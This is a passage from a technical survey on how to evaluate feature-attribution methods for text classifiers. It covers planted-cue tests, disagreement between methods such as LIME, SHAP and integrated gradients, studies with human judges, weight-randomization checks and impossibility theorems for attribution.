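In all these tests, the researchers know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't. They used only images (hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs) and trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared four gradient methods by how similar their highlights were to the correct answer, with 1 meaning identical.

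For hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for one that didn't, so the highlights often pointed to the tag in both cases. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) runs a related check for false alarms, and includes text. It adds an irrelevant cue only after training, so the model can't have learned it.

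Highlights can't show a cue that the inspected input doesn't contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to associate sheep with a coloured patch and then misclassified a picture without the patch. Highlighting parts of that picture couldn't reveal the cause, but tracing the error back to influential training images did. Adebayo and colleagues compared the highlights of a tag-dependent model and a clean model on X-rays without tags. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' highlights did differ. But a user with only one model can't make this comparison, and a difference wouldn't reveal that the tag was the cause.

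They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5. For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad highlights, whether or not they knew about possible cues. The highlights made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about possible cues and used another kind of explanation, which tests the model for concepts that the user names in advance.

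*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. Such cues may also be easier to find in text than in images, since a reader can recognise a suspicious word more readily than a slight blur. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup header is an example. But a classifier can also rely on the length or style of a text, which no highlighted word would reveal.

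Despite these limits, tests with planted cues are useful for ruling methods out. A method that misses a single token that decides the label is a poor choice for finding subtler cues in the same kind of model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their scoring method on a model that is certain to use a known feature. Such tests can rule a method out only for the settings tested. The BERT results are a good reason not to use gradient × input to look for such cues in that model, but the same score found every single-token cue in the LSTM.

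## What agreement, human judgement and theorems can show

Planting cues and retraining both require control over training, so people who have only a finished classifier often look for other support for the scores. They check whether several scoring methods highlight the same words, ask whether readers can use the highlights, scramble the classifier's weights to see whether the scores change, or choose a method because of a theorem about it.

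### How often methods agree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use importance scores. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers themselves couldn't be compared across methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

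Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top k words of two rankings:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the k words that both lists contain.
- **Rank agreement** counts only the words that have the same position in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts only the words that have the same sign in both.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

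The other two compare the order of any chosen set of words. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts AG News texts by topic, and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, which they call severe disagreement. But this measure is very strict. If one method's top words are "superb", "slow", "but" and another's are "but", "superb", "slow", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Two random rankings of a 44-word text would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25, so a rank agreement just below 0.1 is low but above chance. The methods agreed more by the milder measures. The gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, and LIME's rank correlation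 with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6.

The model matters as well. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, ranked all the tokens of 500 texts from each of five datasets, for a BiLSTM with attention and for DistilBERT. These are some of the average Kendall correlations:

| Methods and dataset | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, SST | 0.87 | 0.05 |
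| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME, SST | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME, IMDB | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME, SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The correlation between methods averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and comparisons between closely related methods. At a correlation of 0.11, two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the reference input, and in the deletion tests on DistilBERT, integrated gradients did much worse with that token than with the mask token.

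### Shared errors and different questions

Jain and Wallace required attention weights to agree with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Several later papers presented a higher correlation with other scores as evidence that their version of attention was more faithful. Neely and colleagues reject this reasoning because, unless researchers know the right ranking, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. Several different rankings may be equally faithful summaries of what a model did.

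The toy classifiers show why counting votes doesn't help:

| Word | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gripping" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "moving" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "bad" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ran only the first two methods would see them agree perfectly that neither "gripping" nor "moving" matters, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The second method adds no independent evidence, because it only estimates the first method's scores. The left half of the table measures the effect of removing a single word, while the right half divides the total change among the words, so the disagreement between the two halves isn't an error.

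On trained models too, agreement between methods can be of little value. In Bastings and colleagues' planted-cue tests on BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did equally badly. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the top 40 words chosen by seven methods in 100 film reviews. On its BERT classifier, gradient × input and DeepLIFT shared 87% of these words, while no other pair of methods shared more than 58%. Yet when people tried to infer a review's label from the top words, they did only moderately better with these two methods' words than with random words.

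Developers can even train a classifier so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control the amount of disagreement during training, and takes no position on whether the resulting explanations are right. Consistent explanations may be more convenient for users, but if the classifier was trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer a test of either one.

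In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations of a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, compared with 7% for gradient × input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two used a measure of fidelity to the model.

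### Asking people to use the scores

Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition rewards plausibility, and so does measuring how much the scores overlap with words that annotators have highlighted. In the newsgroup example, annotators would highlight religious terms, so a method that correctly showed the classifier's use of "Posting" would do worse on this measure.

A more informative experiment gives people a task and measures whether the scores help. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, set three such tasks for convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by field:

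1. **Judge the model.** People saw a text with the top three words or phrases of two classifiers that had predicted the same label. They had to choose the more reasonable classifier. One had an F1 score about 9 percentage points higher than the other.
2. **Guess the prediction.** People saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed the label. The classifier's confidence was above 0.9.
3. **Find the true label.** People saw the predicted probabilities and the top words or phrases for and against the predicted label, but not the text. The classifier's confidence was below 0.7.

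People earned 1 point for a right answer if they were confident and 0.5 if not, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Crowd workers judged the reviews, while graduates and postgraduates in science and engineering judged the abstracts. The table shows average points, with reviews before the slash and abstracts after it. Grad-CAM-Text is a gradient method for phrases that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni designed for these networks.

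| Method | Judge the model | Guess the prediction | Find the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
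| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

The first task is closest to debugging, and the methods did poorly on it. On reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights, and people hardly agreed with each other when answering the same question. On abstracts, phrases from relevance propagation and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both classifiers were right (0.24 and 0.22) but not when both were wrong. People also tended to prefer whichever classifier had more text highlighted.

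LIME did best in the second task, but the task favours words that people already associate with a label. Nobody would guess "Atheism" from "Posting", "Host" and "Re", even if those scores are faithful. A list of words typical of the predicted label could do very well even if the classifier had ignored those words. LIME also scored 0.64 on misclassified texts in both datasets, so its highlights often led people to the classifier's wrong label. This counts as a success because the highlights conveyed the prediction. For the same reason, they may convince someone who has to decide whether to trust the prediction that it is correct.

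In the third task, people scored between 0.47 and 0.60 on reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly and between -0.40 and -0.55 on those it had labeled incorrectly. Showing them random words gave much the same result, so people probably followed the displayed prediction. The clearest exception was relevance propagation when it was used to pick out phrases in abstracts. The classifier had labeled one abstract as physics, but the phrases shown as evidence included "derive policy gradients", from which readers could tell that the abstract was about computer science.

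### Inferring the label from the top words

Lu and colleagues ran a larger version of the second task with BERT. They showed the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of 100 IMDB reviews and 100 AG News texts, with dots in place of the hidden words. Five crowd workers guessed each label, and the majority answer counted. The table shows the percentage of texts that they labeled correctly from five words, and an overall score that gives the harder settings more weight:

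| Method | IMDB, 5 words | IMDB, overall | AG News, 5 words | AG News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |

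LIME ranked first in the earlier study but below random words in this one. The two studies used different models and settings. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 altered copies, while Lu and colleagues kept the default settings of the Captum software library. Too few copies could explain LIME's poor result, since its precision in the planted-cue tests dropped sharply with only 100. In deletion tests on IMDB that Lu and colleagues quote from another study, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of seven methods. Lu and colleagues conclude that good results in automated tests don't guarantee that people can use the scores. The reverse also holds, because attention did well with readers even though its weights can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it.

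Showing people more words didn't always help them. With integrated gradients, people labelled 28 reviews correctly from a shorter list but not from some longer one. They recognised one negative review, whose top words included "problem" and "ruins", from 5 or 10 words but not from 20.

BERT had classified all of these texts correctly, so the predicted label was also the true one. Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with misclassified texts and still counted the true label as the right answer. On AG News, five words from integrated gradients led people to the true label in 50 of 100 texts, compared with 15 for random words. Under Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's rules for the second task, those 50 answers would have lost points, because they didn't match the classifier's prediction. Words that point to the true label can help people correct the classifier, but they don't explain why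 BERT chose a different label.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed another test in 2018, for image classifiers, that needs neither human judges nor altered texts. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time or in successively more layers, and compared the scores before and after. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model has learned. In a second version, they trained a model on shuffled labels and checked whether its scores differed from those of one trained on the correct labels.

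Sarpong and Commey list plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as passing both versions. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through activation functions, fails both. They add that passing is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. For example, if someone reversed the sign of every faithful score, the scores would still change with the weights, but every word that supports the prediction would appear to oppose it. A score that depends on the weights in an arbitrary way would also pass.

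Failing is stronger evidence, but what it shows also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a classifier has a single logit and someone flips the sign of every number in its last layer. All predictions reverse, yet the gradient norm of every word stays the same. This is correct, because the norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word, and the flip doesn't change that. Similarity can also come from the text itself. Gradient × input multiplies by the embedding, so words with very small embeddings tend to score near zero whatever the weights are. So there is no obvious threshold for how different the scores should be.

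Pham and colleagues used the test to expose a flaw in a score that averages over BERT's replacements for a word. Predictable words get scores near zero, whatever the classifier has learned.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

People often defend integrated gradients and SHAP by pointing out that they satisfy mathematical axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that two of these properties, completeness and linearity, can prevent a method from answering questions that users commonly ask. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

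The problem appears even with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal the output at the real input minus the output at the reference. Suppose the output rises from 0 at the reference to 3 halfway, then falls to 1 at the real input. The score is +1, but increasing the feature further would lower the output. Changing the curve far from the real input can give the feature any score without changing how the model behaves near that input. Linearity extends this construction to models with several features.

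The theorem is about a user who has to decide between two descriptions of the model near a given input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user sees only the scores. Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer among all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

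specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without the scores, so using them isn't guaranteed to do better. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

The proof assumes that the reference input, or at least some of the reference inputs when there are several, lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours being compared with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and most methods give the right answer for them. Finally, the features must take a range of values, as embeddings do, so the proof does not cover features that only record whether a word is present.

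The same kind of ambiguity still arises with whole words. Here are the three rules from the discussion of deletion tests, for a review with both "gripping" and "moving":

| Rule | Integrated gradients or Shapley values | Drop in output after cutting "gripping" |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both words needed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

An editor who sees the scores 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether cutting "gripping" would do nothing or remove the whole effect. The scores do correctly divide the total change between two words with identical roles, and the theorem doesn't rule out this use.

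The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy two properties, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no scoring method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

### What the theorem leaves open

Because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, scores could still be informative for the networks people train, despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, but didn't test text. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much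 better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as plain gradients, leave-one-out and LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can perfectly separate features that the output is sensitive to from those that it isn't. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on the inputs in question. Suppose a feature may move within a range δ, the output's slope never exceeds L, and a user wants to detect any effect of at least ε. With n randomly chosen inputs, specificity is 1 and

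sensitivity = 1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that can change together, reaching about 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing only the effect of removing one particular word takes a single extra run, a method called leave-one-out.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. Giving "gripping" and "moving" a single group score of 1 would avoid dividing the credit between them.

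*Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose "Great Britain" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and a classifier counts "great" and subtracts the count of "Britain" so that the country's name doesn't count as praise. "Britain" then scores −1. This score accurately describes the classifier, which does use the word, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that reviews mentioning Britain tend to be negative.

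### Each method's own neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Tessa Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, helps explain why methods disagree by treating each method as a simple approximation of the model over its own neighbourhood of the input. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the paper proves that for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, there is always some neighbourhood in which the scores don't match the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' own result is more serious, because the failure it describes occurs right around the input that the scores are meant to explain.

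The negation rule is a simple example, since LIME's coefficient for "bad" ranges from nearly −1 to nearly 1, depending on how many words its altered copies of the text keep. Any single score for "bad" must therefore be off by at least about 1 for some choice of copies. Two methods that report 1 and −1 could both be accurate, and the choice between them depends on which altered copies the user cares about.

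Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices. The examples in the last column come from calculations in the earlier sections:

| Choice | What it determines | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the output would be without certain words | "San" scores 0 or 0.4, although the classifier ignores it |
| Reference | What the text is compared with | "Bad" scores 0 against an empty text and 1 against "not" alone |
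| Path | How the reference turns into the text | "Bad" scores 0 on the straight path and −1 if it fades in first |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count, and how much | "Bad" scores 0 if copies keep half of the words and 0.8 if they keep 90% |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides the relevance it passes back | Of a share of 8, the vector gets 4 under AttnLRP and 8 under CP-LRP |

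Their survey ends with a ten-item checklist for papers that report such scores, meant to show readers which assumptions the results depend on. If two papers' results conflict, readers can then check whether both addressed the same question. But the stated assumptions may still not suit the user's question, and stating them offers little protection against deception, since developers can train models to produce innocent-looking scores.
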